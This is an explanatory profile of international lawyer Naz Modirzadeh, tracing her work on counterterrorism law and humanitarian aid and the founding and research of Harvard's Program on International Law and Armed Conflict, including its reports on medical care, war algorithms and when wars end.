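# Naz Modirzadeh: her career in the law of war and the founding of Harvard's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict

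## Who is Naz Modirzadeh, and what did she do before 2014?

Naz K. Modirzadeh is an international lawyer and Harvard Law School professor of practice (a post for people whose standing rests largely on professional experience). Her faculty profile, *Naz K. Modirzadeh*, also lists her as interim vice dean for the graduate program and international legal studies, and as founding director of the Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (PILAC), which dates from 2014. Before that, she worked in human rights research, university teaching and humanitarian policy. From about 2010, much of her work dealt with how aid can reach civilians when the armed group that controls their territory is on a terrorist list.

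### The law she works on

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight and whom they must spare. It binds both sides, whoever started the war. A separate body of law on the use of force (*jus ad bellum*), which rests chiefly on the UN Charter, governs whether a state may resort to force at all, so a state can go to war lawfully and still commit war crimes. International human rights law covers what states owe to individuals in peacetime and, many lawyers argue, in war. Modirzadeh has argued that extending it to battlefields abroad may harm the civilians it is meant to help.

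Wars fall into two legal categories. An international armed conflict is fought between states, and most of the 1949 Geneva Conventions applies to it. In a non-international armed conflict, at least one side is a non-state armed group, and far fewer treaty rules apply. The main ones are Common Article 3, so called because it appears in all four conventions, and Additional Protocol II of 1977, which applies only above a higher threshold.

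Counterterrorism law comes instead from national criminal codes, financial sanctions and UN Security Council resolutions. Much of it relies on lists: once a government or the UN has designated an armed group as terrorist, supporting that group can be a crime or a breach of sanctions. PILAC's *Intersections between state responses to terrorism and to humanitarian emergencies* traces the growth of these measures to the late 1990s and the response to al-Qaeda. Some listed groups are also parties to non-international armed conflicts, so both counterterrorism law and the law of war apply to them.

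An aid agency that wants to truck supplies into a district controlled by a listed group has little choice but to deal with the group, since its commanders can close the road. Common Article 3 allows an impartial humanitarian body to offer its services to the parties to the conflict, and the group is one of them. Talking to the group does not make it legitimate. Under Common Article 3, applying international humanitarian law does not change the parties' legal status, according to a workshop paper by the International Peace Institute (2018), a think tank.

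The group's men might also demand a toll at a checkpoint, and the agency might have to teach the group's local officials to run the water units. Modirzadeh, Lewis and Bruderlein (2011) explain in *Humanitarian engagement under counter-terrorism* how United States law treats such dealings. A federal statute forbids anyone to knowingly provide "material support or resources" to a foreign terrorist organisation. The toll would count as support because it is property, and the lesson could well count as "training", which the statute defines as instruction in a specific skill rather than general knowledge. The agency's good purpose is no defence, because the prosecutor need only show that the agency knew the group was listed as a terrorist organisation or had engaged in terrorism. When the article appeared, the maximum penalty was fifteen years in prison, or life if someone died as a result.

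The statute exempts medicine and religious materials, but a congressional report on the original bill limited "medicine" to the medicine itself, which excludes medical supplies. A lawyer told a House subcommittee in 2005 that the exemption also excludes the water systems, toilets and tents that stop epidemics among displaced people. The Secretary of State can approve some forms of support in advance, on narrow grounds. The statute also applies far beyond the United States. A foreign aid worker could face prosecution on entering the country even if their employer has no American staff or operations.

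### Berkeley, Harvard, Human Rights Watch, Cairo

Modirzadeh earned a B.A. in political science from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1999 and a law degree (J.D.) from Harvard in 2002. There she belonged to "Ambivalent Activism", a circle around the law school's Human Rights Program. In the acknowledgements of a 2006 article, she described it as a six-year conversation, so it probably began around the time she started law school.

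The only exact dates for her early jobs come from a footnote in *Taking Islamic Law Seriously*, Modirzadeh's study of how human rights organisations handle Islamic law. She writes there that the article draws on her time as a consultant researcher in the Middle East and North Africa division of Human Rights Watch, from September 2003 to August 2004. Human Rights Watch is a non-governmental organisation that investigates abuses and publishes reports to put pressure on governments. She doesn't name the reports she worked on for the organisation. A later biography from the Counterterrorism and Humanitarian Engagement Project at Harvard mentions monitoring reports on torture among her publications but gives no titles or publisher, so it is not safe to attribute any particular Human Rights Watch report to her.

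She went almost directly from there to Egypt, where in the fall of 2004 she was teaching a course on human rights in the Middle East and Africa at the American University in Cairo. By the time the article came out, she was an assistant professor and director of the university's graduate programme in international human rights law. The post brought her some public notice as a critic of her former employer. In The Forward's *Turn to Sharia To Promote Human Rights in Muslim Countries*, Kathleen Peratis quoted "a young scholar at American University in Cairo" who found the standard human rights reports on Muslim countries "irrelevant and off-key" because they avoided Islamic law altogether. "In a zero sum calculus, God always wins," Modirzadeh told her. Peratis, a trustee of Human Rights Watch, relayed the complaint with evident sympathy.

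Modirzadeh next worked for Harvard's Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research (HPCR). The first firm evidence of her there is from July 2008, so she must have moved between 2006 and mid-2008, unless she held both posts for a time. She may also have worked at HPCR earlier. Harvard Law School's notice of her appointment as professor of practice lists HPCR first, then Human Rights Watch, then Cairo, but gives no dates for them. Her 2006 acknowledgements thank HPCR's director and people at the Afghan Independent Human Rights Commission in Kabul. HPCR co-hosted a meeting on Afghan constitutional and legal reform with that commission, according to the programme's *Roundtable Report on Human Rights and Rule of Law*. More than a year also passed between her law degree and her first day at Human Rights Watch. None of this proves that she worked for HPCR in that year, and the roundtable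 report is not evidence that she wrote it.

### HPCR

HPCR was a research and advisory programme at the Harvard School of Public Health. According to HPCR's *Humanitarian Action under Scrutiny* (2011), it began in August 2000, in close cooperation with the Swiss government and the United Nations. In *Swiss put up cash for new Harvard humanitarian research programme*, Probert reported for the Swiss broadcaster's news site that Swiss State Secretary Franz von Däniken had announced a three-year grant of $1.8 million to start the programme, at the opening of a Swiss science consulate in Massachusetts. In return, the programme was to advise UN agencies and non-governmental organisations on preventing conflict, building peace and protecting civilians. It was to take a particular interest in using information technology to link academics and policymakers with aid workers in the field.

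Its head was Claude Bruderlein, a Swiss lawyer who came to Harvard from the office of the UN Secretary-General. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Claude Bruderlein* records that he had advised the Secretary-General on humanitarian affairs, above all on negotiating access for aid and aiming sanctions more narrowly, and had served the Security Council as an expert on what sanctions did to people in Sudan, Burundi and Sierra Leone. Before that he was a delegate in Iran, Israel and the Occupied Territories, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Yemen for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions. He became Modirzadeh's co-author on the convoy example, in which the two subjects he had handled at the UN, negotiated access and sanctions, come into conflict.

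HPCR trained people as well as studying the law. In July 2008 it ran an advanced course on humanitarian law and policy and, with the ICRC, held a public panel on the future of IHL. *The Future of IHL* (2008), the panel's announcement, lists Modirzadeh as a senior associate of the programme. She sat on the panel with the head of the ICRC's legal division, a principal legal officer of the UN, and Bruderlein, and the panel took questions from aid workers over the web. HPCR's research included a manual on the law of air and missile warfare, but this was not Modirzadeh's project. PHAP, a professional association for humanitarian workers that Bruderlein co-founded, credits Bruno Demeyere with coordinating it.

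*Modirzadeh: The Dark Sides of Convergence* (2010), a blog notice of her new paper, still places her at HPCR in June 2010. By 2011 she had become associate director, according to the programme's notes to its monthly web seminars. Those notes, the best evidence of her work there, list her as a moderator of more than a dozen sessions, usually with Bruderlein or Dustin Lewis, a younger colleague. The sessions covered air warfare, attacks on schools, accountability for violations in Sri Lanka, aid in Sudan on the eve of the southern referendum, and the killing of individuals away from any battlefield. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court gave the keynote at the session on Libya. Panels often included speakers from opposing sides. The panel on the American material support law included David Cole, who had argued against that law in the Supreme Court, and Kenneth Wainstein, a former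 Homeland Security Advisor.

### A conflict of norms

The Supreme Court decided the case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in June 2010. The plaintiffs wanted to train members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a listed group, to use international law to settle disputes and to petition bodies such as the UN. They also wanted to engage in political advocacy for Kurds in Turkey and Tamils in Sri Lanka. They had not yet done so for fear of prosecution, and asked the courts to rule that the Constitution protected these activities. The Court upheld the statute by six votes to three. The majority accepted Congress's finding that any contribution to such an organisation furthers its crimes, because help with lawful activities frees resources for violent ones. Advocacy that was not coordinated with the group remained lawful. The dissenters would have required the government to prove at least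 that the defendants knew their support was significantly likely to help the group's terrorist aims.

The following month, HPCR began a research project on the consequences for aid. It issued a working paper in February 2011, which Modirzadeh, Lewis and Bruderlein turned into their article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*. The issue is dated September 2011, but the article's notes cite web pages that the authors visited in January 2012. By then Modirzadeh had left HPCR. The article lists her as a fellow of the Harvard Law School–Brookings Project on Law and Security, and only the other two as HPCR staff.

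The article examines the obligations of the United States under international law, which, as Modirzadeh and her colleagues observe, neither the plaintiffs nor the government raised in the court case and the Court did not address. American lawyers normally challenge a federal statute on constitutional grounds, so the most prominent judgment on material support left open whether the statute is compatible with the Geneva Conventions. Modirzadeh and her colleagues accept that IHL gives aid agencies no unlimited right of access, and that Additional Protocol II requires the consent of the state concerned. But they argue that since 1949 a party to a civil war has had no ground to treat an offer of impartial aid to the other side as an unfriendly act, and that counterterrorism law reverses that assumption.

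They find the same contradiction in the Security Council's resolutions. In resolutions on particular wars, the Council had called on all parties, including armed groups, to let aid through, and had asked humanitarian organisations to help monitor violations by such groups, especially against women and children. Yet Resolution 1373, adopted soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, requires every state to refrain from "any form of support, active or passive" to those involved in terrorism. A parallel regime under Resolution 1267 freezes the assets of named people and bodies with links to al-Qaeda or the Taliban; in March 2011 its list held 395 individuals and 92 entities. They distinguish these resolutions from the American statute, which is clearer and has stronger effects, but they worry that a government can cite the resolutions as its reason for keeping aid workers away from rebels.

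The article offers four explanations for why states promote aid while outlawing the contacts it depends on, and does not choose among them. States may want total prohibition and accept the loss of aid. They may only want mitigation, making agencies more careful about what leaks to armed groups. The cause may be fragmentation, with one part of a government unaware of what another is doing. Or states may aim at co-optation, drawing aid agencies into their own security plans. On co-optation, the article cites Richard Holbrooke, then the American envoy to the region, who estimated that aid groups held 90 percent of U.S. knowledge about Afghanistan. Fragmentation has the clearest evidence behind it. The United States was the world's largest humanitarian donor, giving more than $4 billion a year in 2008 and 2009, yet its own criminal law put some of the work it funded at risk.

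The authors admit that the evidence of actual harm was thin. They describe a continuing trend of non-prosecution of international aid organisations and note the lack of empirical studies. They are concerned with effects short of a trial, one of which is lost funding. They cite a report by Jeffrey Gettleman in the *New York Times* that American funding for aid in Somalia, where the listed group al-Shabaab held much of the country, fell by more than half between 2008 and 2009, partly because UN agencies and charities refused to sign an agreement to police the distribution of aid more closely. Another is what lawyers call a chilling effect, in which agencies unsure of what the law allows give up lawful work. Agencies may also avoid staff or partners from certain countries or faiths. The authors have only anecdotes of this chilling effect, about cancelled training and smaller grant proposals,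 and they concede that it may be impossible to measure.

The article describes several options for aid agencies, all of them bad. Agencies could press for a new treaty or declaration, but governments that now describe their civil wars as counterterrorism have little reason to agree to one. They could write their own professional standards, which would open sensitive dealings to outside scrutiny. Some might "opt out" of territory under listed groups and leave the civilians there with less help. Others might stay "below the radar", for instance by hiring cars from private firms instead of paying a group's taxes, or by passing off technical training as an informal community meeting. That keeps aid moving, but it exposes the agency to legal liability and gives the armed group leverage over an agency with something to hide. Or agencies could "opt in" to operations under political and security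 leadership and lose the independence that made armed groups willing to talk to them. The article recommends none of these options and ends by calling for better negotiating skills and legal knowledge, a modest response to the problem it describes.

Modirzadeh and Lewis later critically examined this line of work in *Humanitarian values in a counterterrorism era* (2021), an opinion note for the same journal. They wrote of being "humbled by a decade of experience" and set out to assess their own part in shaping the response.

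### The CHE Project

In her new post, Modirzadeh was a senior fellow at a joint venture of Harvard Law School and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. She ran the Counterterrorism and Humanitarian Engagement Project (CHE Project), which took up the question HPCR had raised of how to run large aid operations where listed groups are active. This work also had Swiss funding, from the foreign ministry, according to the project's *About* page.

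The Counterterrorism and Humanitarian Engagement Project combined legal research with private discussion in a working group. By the project's own description, its research covered IHL, human rights law, counterterrorism rules and the regulations that put them into effect. The working group's members, who included lawyers and advocates, came from major aid organisations, UN humanitarian agencies and research institutes, according to the project's *Working Group* page. HPCR had convened a similar group. Mackintosh, Elhawary and Metcalfe acknowledged that group's materials in a policy brief for the Overseas Development Institute in London, and thanked Modirzadeh and Lewis for comments on a draft.

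Lewis also moved to the law school. The Counterterrorism and Humanitarian Engagement Project's *Senior Researcher* page describes him as the principal researcher on counterterrorism clauses in grant agreements. Most aid agencies encounter counterterrorism law in a contract long before they face it in court. The 2011 article had already described one such clause. Every non-governmental organisation that applied for a grant from USAID, the American aid agency, had to certify that it had given no material support to listed people or groups in the past ten years and would give none in future. It also had to take account of any public information that should have alerted it to someone's terrorist ties. An agency that signs such a certificate has to vet its partners, regardless of the chance of prosecution.

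Modirzadeh took the argument to aid agencies in undated slides for an event of VOICE, a network of European aid organisations. The slides described "two countervailing trajectories", in which one set of norms promotes contact with armed groups for the sake of access and another restricts or criminalises it. One slide, with a graphic that Lewis made in 2011, covered groups that appear on both the American list of foreign terrorist organisations and the list behind the UN's system for monitoring abuses against children in war. The UN system relies on aid workers to help document these groups' abuses, but American law makes it risky for those workers to offer the groups training in how to stop.

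The Counterterrorism and Humanitarian Engagement Project began publishing papers in March 2013. Its *Research and Policy Publications* page lists two from May 2014, an analysis of the grant clauses and a study by Sean Watts of IHL and Security Council practice on urban sieges. Harvard Law School also set up PILAC in 2014.

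## How was PILAC founded, and who runs it with her?

PILAC began work at Harvard Law School in 2014 with seed money from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. Modirzadeh's two earlier research bases at Harvard, HPCR and the CHE Project, had also received Swiss funding. *About PILAC* says the Swiss grant made the programme possible but does not state the amount.

### A gap among the national security centres

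More and more research centres on national security law and policy were opening at the time. According to *Welcome to Harvard Law School’s Program on International Law and Armed Conflict*, a notice on the security law website Just Security, PILAC would complement them by focusing on public international law, which governs relations between states.

National security law in the United States is largely domestic law about what the Constitution and Congress allow the president, the courts and the intelligence agencies to do. A case such as *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* can be decided without any ruling on international law. PILAC covers the law on the use of force, IHL, human rights law, international criminal law and the law of state responsibility, which determines when a state is responsible for a breach and what it must then do.

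Just Security named three opening topics. One was humanitarian protection where armed groups control territory, already the subject of the CHE Project. Another was medical care for wounded fighters. IHL protects medical staff who treat the wounded of any side, but some counterterrorism laws put doctors at risk of prosecution for treating members of listed groups. The third was how much a commander must know before launching an attack. IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, but no treaty specifies how much information is enough.

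The notice's claim that these topics had not yet received the kind of expert attention PILAC offered is overstated for the first, which HPCR had taken up in 2010. Just Security was also not an independent source, because one of its contributors, Michael Schmitt, was to be PILAC's first fellow. The University of Exeter in England, where Schmitt was a professor, announced the appointment on October 1 in *Professor Schmitt receives position in new Harvard Law School program* (2014).

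The CHE Project continued after PILAC opened. PILAC seems to have absorbed it, since several of PILAC's student assistants name it as the project they worked on. PILAC had left national security law to others, but in September 2026 the law school launched a National Security Law & Policy Initiative for scholars, policymakers, practitioners and students, according to Harvard Law Today's *Harvard Law School launches new initiative on national security law and policy*.

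### Gabriella Blum

Modirzadeh and Gabriella Blum headed PILAC together from the start. As founding director, Modirzadeh runs the whole programme. She develops its research and deals with senior people in armed forces, governments and aid organisations, according to Harvard Law School's notice of her professorship. Blum is the faculty director, and her duties are less clear. Her title may partly reflect rank, as Modirzadeh was a new lecturer in 2014 and Blum had been on the permanent faculty since 2007.

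Blum is the Rita E. Hauser Professor of Human Rights and Humanitarian Law. Before she joined the Harvard faculty in autumn 2005, she spent seven years as a senior legal adviser in the Israeli military's international law department and one year as a strategy adviser to Israel's National Security Council, according to Harvard Law School's *Gabriella Blum*. She earned two law degrees at Harvard, a master's in 2001 and a doctorate in 2003. The Harvard Crimson's *HLS Professor Gabriella Blum To Serve as Radcliffe Interim Dean* (2026) reports that she returned to the military in 2003 to lead the international law department's counter-terrorism desk.

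She helped draft the legal guidelines for Israel's targeted killings, operations to kill a specific person. In 2018 she told The Intercept that the guidelines allowed such killings only as an exception, when there was no alternative, and that she thought Israel had begun to go beyond them. One of PILAC's first projects, under way by autumn 2014, dealt with a related subject, states' use of lethal force outside their own territory.

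So Blum came to the law of war from inside an army, and Modirzadeh from organisations that investigate abuses or try to deliver aid. They were already connected through the Harvard Law School–Brookings Project on Law and Security, where Modirzadeh had been a fellow. *Gabriella Blum*, an undated biography from the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, lists Blum as the project's co-director. Her tie to Brookings has since ended, as the Brookings Institution's *Gabriella Blum* lists her as a former expert.

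In October 2026 Harvard named Blum interim dean of the Radcliffe Institute, its institute for advanced study, and she took over at the start of November. When Harvard announced the move, she was still PILAC's faculty director and the law school's vice dean for the graduate program and international legal studies. Modirzadeh is now interim vice dean. It is less certain whether Blum has kept the PILAC post. PILAC's 2026 team page lists her first, followed by Modirzadeh, Dustin Lewis and Taha Wiheba, but gives no titles.

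Blum's Radcliffe appointment also drew attention to her military service. About 20 Harvard affiliates protested over it on November 18 outside her first meeting with the institute's staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Protestors Rally Outside Radcliffe Interim Dean Gabriella Blum's First All-Staff Meeting* (2026).

### Dustin Lewis

Lewis, the research director, has worked with Modirzadeh at HPCR, the Counterterrorism and Humanitarian Engagement (CHE) Project and PILAC. He studied history at Harvard College and has a master's in human rights law and criminal justice from Utrecht. The CHE Project's page on him lists several early jobs without dates. He was a research assistant to Harvey Silverglate, a criminal defence and civil liberties lawyer, and a visiting professional in chambers at the International Criminal Court. He also managed projects for the law school library and was a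 project manager and technical lead at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society.

Lewis was a program associate at HPCR and a senior researcher at the law school during the CHE Project. He was a senior researcher at PILAC in about 2019, according to *Dustin A. Lewis*, his contributor page on the ICRC's law blog. The date of his promotion to research director is not public, but *Mr. Dustin A. Lewis*, a United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law biography from 2022 or later, lists him in that role. He is also an associate senior researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose page, *Dustin A. Lewis*, gives both current titles.

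Lewis helped build Modirzadeh's first course at the law school, "International Humanitarian Law/Laws of War", which she taught in autumn 2014. They posted the reading list on H2O, Harvard's open casebook platform, with links to whatever was publicly available, and invited criticism of the list (Modirzadeh and Lewis 2014). Roughly the first two-thirds of the course covered established doctrine, and the rest applied it to current disputes, such as what happens when civilians take a direct part in the fighting.

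The main aim was for students to master doctrine, on the assumption that they need it before they can hold informed opinions or criticise the law. They also had to learn to tell *lex lata*, the law as it stands, from *lex ferenda*, the law as someone would like it to be. PILAC tries to keep to *lex lata* in its own publications.

### How the programme works

PILAC has a small staff and many student research assistants, most of them from Harvard's J.D. programme or its LL.M., a master's degree in law. The students gather much of the evidence, which is important work because part of the law of war is customary: it arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. To show that a customary rule exists, a researcher has to document what many governments have done and said, often in several languages.

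One PILAC student worked through state practice on lethal force in English and Arabic. Another helped develop a dataset of armed conflicts since 1945. Others studied "Article 51 reports", in which states notify the UN Security Council that they have used force in self-defence. A student from Harvard's design school looked for ways to present the research graphically.

Some of PILAC's research topics come from conversations with practitioners. When PILAC began, many people expected President Obama to end the war in Afghanistan soon. Modirzadeh and her colleagues asked members of allied armed forces, scholars and lawyers at non-governmental organisations how anyone would know that the war was over. Some said it would end when all detainees were released, others when the fighting stopped, and others only when the enemy was completely defeated. PILAC turned this disagreement into a research project.

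The publications range from short primers to long reports and catalogues of evidence. PILAC also holds senior-level workshops with the ICRC's Washington delegation and military institutions, and Lewis is one of the main organisers. The workshops have covered topics including urban sieges, the Guantánamo detentions, military uses of outer space, partnered warfare (fighting alongside or through allies) and artificial intelligence in war. The staff also brief governments, UN bodies and aid organisations. Modirzadeh has briefed the Security Council, the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council, according to Harvard Law School.

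PILAC "does not engage in advocacy" and takes no institutional position on contested legal or policy questions, although its contributors may take their own. In 2017 the Harvard Law Bulletin asked Modirzadeh whether the law needed to change to fit new kinds of conflict. "We are very careful to not take prescriptive policy positions," she replied. She thought an institution like the law school should research international law and its practical application rigorously, without advocating particular outcomes.

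The rule makes it easier for people who disagree to use the same work. A military institution can help host a workshop on Guantánamo without seeming to join a campaign to close it, and the ICRC can take part without risking its neutrality. A former Israeli military lawyer and a former Human Rights Watch researcher can publish together without first agreeing on what governments should do. The rule also helps counter the suspicion that a programme founded with a foreign ministry's money will promote that ministry's policies.

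But it can stop the work short where a reader most wants an answer. In the same interview, Modirzadeh described a lack of law on how wars end, with serious consequences for who may be detained or killed, but she offered no rule to fill the gap and formally left that to states. Some states may prefer the gap because it leaves them free to keep fighting or holding prisoners, and a careful description of the problem gives them little reason to solve it.

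The rule is also hard to follow completely. Modirzadeh told the Bulletin that the discussion should include states outside the so-called war on terror, which is a mild recommendation. PILAC's description of itself "reaffirms the centrality of international law" in regulating war, a position not every government would accept. The rule applies to the programme but not to its director, who argues for definite conclusions in articles under her own name.

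### Her posts at the law school and outside it

Modirzadeh was already running PILAC when she became a professor. She joined the faculty as a lecturer on law in autumn 2014 and became a professor of practice in May 2016, according to the *Shop by Author* page of Harvard Law School's case-study catalogue.

Martha Minow, then the dean, cited Modirzadeh's "groundbreaking work on humanitarian law and armed conflict" and called her a gifted teacher whose analysis influenced decision-makers at the highest levels. Minow also thought Modirzadeh combined human rights law, the law of armed conflict and Islamic law in new ways. These reasons fit a professorship of practice because they rest on her influence outside the university as well as on her scholarship.

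She now teaches the law of war and public international law more generally, and has led smaller classes on the Security Council, international lawyering, counterterrorism law and the statecraft of the Global South. The Class of 2026 chose her for the Sacks-Freund Award, which recognises teaching ability, attention to students' concerns and contributions to student life. The award is better evidence of her teaching than the dean's praise because students chose her for it.

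Modirzadeh probably became interim vice dean in November 2026, when Blum left for Radcliffe. The law school has not published a start date, but The Harvard Crimson reported that Blum still held the post on October 30, and Modirzadeh's faculty profile listed it by December 4.

When she was appointed in 2016, she also held non-resident research posts at the U.S. Naval War College's Stockton Center, which studies international law, and at the Overseas Development Institute's Humanitarian Policy Group. She sat on the board of PHAP, the professional association that Bruderlein co-founded. Her current profile lists none of these three posts but mentions past service on advisory boards for the UN and others. She is now on the editorial board of the *International Review of the Red Cross*, which published her 2011 article with Lewis and Bruderlein.

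She is also a trustee of the International Crisis Group, an organisation that works to prevent and end wars. It named her one of ten new trustees, along with Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark, and Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser of India. She probably joined the board after the law school's 2016 notice, which does not mention the seat, but the Crisis Group's announcement is undated. As a trustee, she helps oversee work that the Crisis Group says includes "high-level advocacy", a kind of campaigning that PILAC rules out for itself.

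## What has PILAC produced under her direction?

Modirzadeh, Blum and Lewis co-wrote PILAC's reports on medical care for wounded fighters (2015), algorithms in war (2016), the end of armed conflicts (2017) and states' silence about claims of self-defence (2019). They share the credit, so readers cannot tell which parts are hers. She has also briefed members of the UN Security Council in person on aid and on self-defence.

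### Medical care for wounded fighters

*Medical Care in Armed Conflict* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2015) examines how far the law of war protects doctors who treat wounded fighters from groups on terrorist lists. Suppose a surgeon in a rebel-held town operates on such a fighter, who is too badly hurt to fight. The law of war has required care for such people since 1864, whichever side they fought on, but a prosecutor might still call the operation support for terrorism. The paper compares the treaties with Security Council practice and with prosecutions in Colombia, Peru and the United States.

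The answer depends on the kind of war and on which treaties the prosecuting state has ratified. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids states to convict or mistreat anyone for nursing a wounded combatant, but only in wars between states. Two 1977 treaties go further and ban any punishment for medical work that follows medical ethics, whoever benefits from it. Additional Protocol I applies this ban to wars between states, and Additional Protocol II applies it to non-international armed conflicts above the protocol's threshold. If the surgeon's town is in a civil war, no treaty rule bars the state from punishing the surgeon if it has not ratified Protocol II or the fighting stays below the threshold.

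The United States has ratified neither protocol. Its June 2015 Law of War Manual gives material support to an armed group as an example of conduct that a state may punish in a non-international armed conflict. Lewis and colleagues read the material support statute as one that could in principle apply to a doctor in a Syrian field hospital who dressed the wounds of a fighter she knew belonged to the al-Nusra Front, a listed group. On their reading, her care would be "expert advice or assistance", which the narrow exemption for medicine does not cover.

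The American prosecution that PILAC examined most closely had a less sympathetic defendant. In 2005 Rafiq Sabir, an emergency doctor from New York, offered an undercover FBI agent his help treating wounded al-Qaeda fighters in Saudi Arabia, where he worked at a military hospital. At the same meeting he swore allegiance to al-Qaeda. He was sentenced to 25 years in prison. His lawyer had asked what would happen to a hospital doctor who treated a jihadist by chance, or to Doctors Without Borders. Judge Loretta Preska replied that neither had anything to fear, because they would not be working under the group's direction or control. Her answer relied on the statute's definition of "personnel", so it does not clearly cover the Syrian doctor, whose risk comes from the words "expert advice or assistance". Neither side seems to have raised IHL in Sabir's case, and neither side raised international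 law in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*.

Ratifying Protocol II helps protect medical care from prosecution, but not reliably. Colombia joined it in 1995, which displaced an earlier rule that medical care for the FARC guerrillas could amount to the crime of rebellion. In 2007 its Constitutional Court held that the duty to respect medical work had become customary law. Yet the Colombian Supreme Court later upheld the conviction of a medical professional who had operated on FARC members and referred them to specialised clinics. It held that the referrals were not protected medical activity, but critics argued that referring patients is part of a medical professional's work.

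In 1996, seven years after Peru joined the protocol, anonymous judges sentenced Dr María De La Cruz-Flores to 20 years in prison for collaborating with the Shining Path, a Maoist rebel group. Part of the case against her was that she had assisted at a skin graft on a man's burned hand. She spent more than eight years in detention before her conditional release. In 2004 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Peru had violated her rights, in part by penalising medical work that a physician has a duty to perform.

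PILAC also reviewed the reasons the Security Council's sanctions committee gave for adding names to its al-Qaeda list. The committee had listed nobody for medical activity alone, but in four cases it cited medical activity alongside more serious charges such as bombing or funding. One entry mentioned the secret treatment of wounded al-Qaeda members. Lewis and colleagues infer that the Council regards medical care as a form of forbidden support. Four entries out of 300 are limited evidence for this, but the Council's definition of support is broad enough to allow that reading.

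They conclude that some prosecutions of doctors probably breach treaties, while others breach no clear rule. Better enforcement would address the first kind, but preventing the second would require new law.

In 2016 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2286 on the protection of medical staff and facilities in war. There is no evidence that PILAC's report prompted the resolution. In *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Gillard (2026) finds that some warring parties still take measures that suggest they reject the principle that wounded enemies are entitled to care.

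### War algorithms

By 2016 the legal debate about machines in war was mostly about "autonomous weapon systems". In *War-Algorithm Accountability*, Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh (2016) proposed the war algorithm as the unit of analysis instead. They defined it as an algorithm that is expressed in computer code, takes effect through a built system, and is capable of operating in relation to armed conflict. The paper is mainly concerned with systems that can help make a "choice" and carry it out without further human intervention.

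A ship's missile defence meets all the conditions. Its code works out whether an incoming object is a missile and where to intercept it, and the launcher acts on the result. Navies have had such systems for decades, so a war algorithm need not involve recent artificial intelligence. The software of a driverless vehicle that moves detainees out of a combat zone also qualifies, although the vehicle is unarmed, because IHL governs how an army treats its detainees and a bad route could get them killed.

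That vehicle shows one reason the authors disliked the older term. Talks about autonomous weapons leave out guarding prisoners, medical care, aid deliveries and logistics, even when these use the same technology. The older term also had no agreed meaning. PILAC found that some people used it for an automated component of an existing weapon, and others for a machine that could sense, learn and launch attacks by itself. Campaigners wanted a ban and many lawyers preferred to regulate through existing IHL, but they had not agreed on what to ban or regulate. A common definition today, as in *Warfare* (2026), an introductory entry on the subject, is a weapon that, once switched on, selects and engages targets without human intervention.

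The new term has the opposite weakness. It covers any algorithm capable of operating in war, which would include a good deal of civilian software. "War-Algorithm Accountability" accepts this because much of the technology has both civilian and military uses. But one rule could hardly fit both a missile interceptor and software that schedules supplies, so the term seems better suited to finding what needs regulation than to drafting a treaty.

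The report describes three routes to accountability. Under state responsibility, a state owes a remedy when conduct legally attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Individuals can face trial for war crimes and other international crimes. The third route, which the report calls "scrutiny governance", includes independent monitoring, codes of conduct, software designed so that auditors can check it, and self-regulation among technologists. It does not require proof that anyone broke the law.

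Algorithms that learn make the two legal routes harder to use. If nobody could foresee what a system would do, or reconstruct afterwards why it did it, a prosecutor will struggle to show that a particular person is to blame. The authors also doubt that code can make some of the judgments IHL demands, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. They concede that states and individuals rarely answer for violations even without these complications, so they look to softer measures, although some of the groups behind those measures have commercial or ideological interests.

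In *Accountability for Algorithmic Autonomy in War*, Blum, Lewis and Modirzadeh (2016) profiled more than three dozen weapons that commentators had called autonomous and looked closely at the policies of Switzerland, the Netherlands, France, the United States and the United Kingdom. They also catalogued dozens of states' statements at UN expert meetings in 2015 and 2016. About two dozen states had endorsed "meaningful human control" over such weapons without settling what it meant. The authors found no rule of customary law specific to autonomous weapons, "at least not yet".

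Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, reviewed the report for the website Lawfare. In *War-Algorithm Accountability*, Anderson (2016) called it "one of the most interesting new interventions in the last couple of years" on weapons autonomy. He thought its catalogue of states' positions valuable enough to publish separately. He expected to disagree with some of the report's ideas about accountability and how they bridge the gap between human and machine, but he put off a detailed critique, so his warm first reaction does not test the argument.

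Ten years later, diplomatic talks still focus on weapons. On November 21, 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and that the agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. The driverless detainee vehicle would fall outside these talks, as it did in 2016.

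Lewis has continued to work on the practical side of the subject. On April 15, 2026, he took part in an expert exchange in Kyiv that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) convened on legal reviews of weapons, in which a state checks whether it may lawfully use a new weapon. According to PILAC's *Events and Activities*, the topic was reviews where development, purchase and modification are "decentralized". These reviews are easier when a weapon has one maker and a fixed design.

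### When a war with an armed group ends

In war, a state may kill enemy fighters as a matter of course and hold captured ones without charge. In peacetime, human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. The date a war ends therefore matters a great deal to a prisoner at Guantánamo or someone on a target list. It also affects aid agencies, which generally have a stronger legal claim to reach civilians during an armed conflict, and prosecutors, because a war crime must be connected to a war.

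In *Indefinite War* (2017), Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum searched treaties, court decisions and scholarship for the rule that determines when an armed conflict ends. They concluded that for many conflicts the law gives too little guidance. Even for wars between states, the treaties use several phrases, such as "the cessation of active hostilities" and "the general close of military operations", and lawyers disagree about what they mean. It is still debatable whether the 1953 armistice ended the Korean War or only suspended it.

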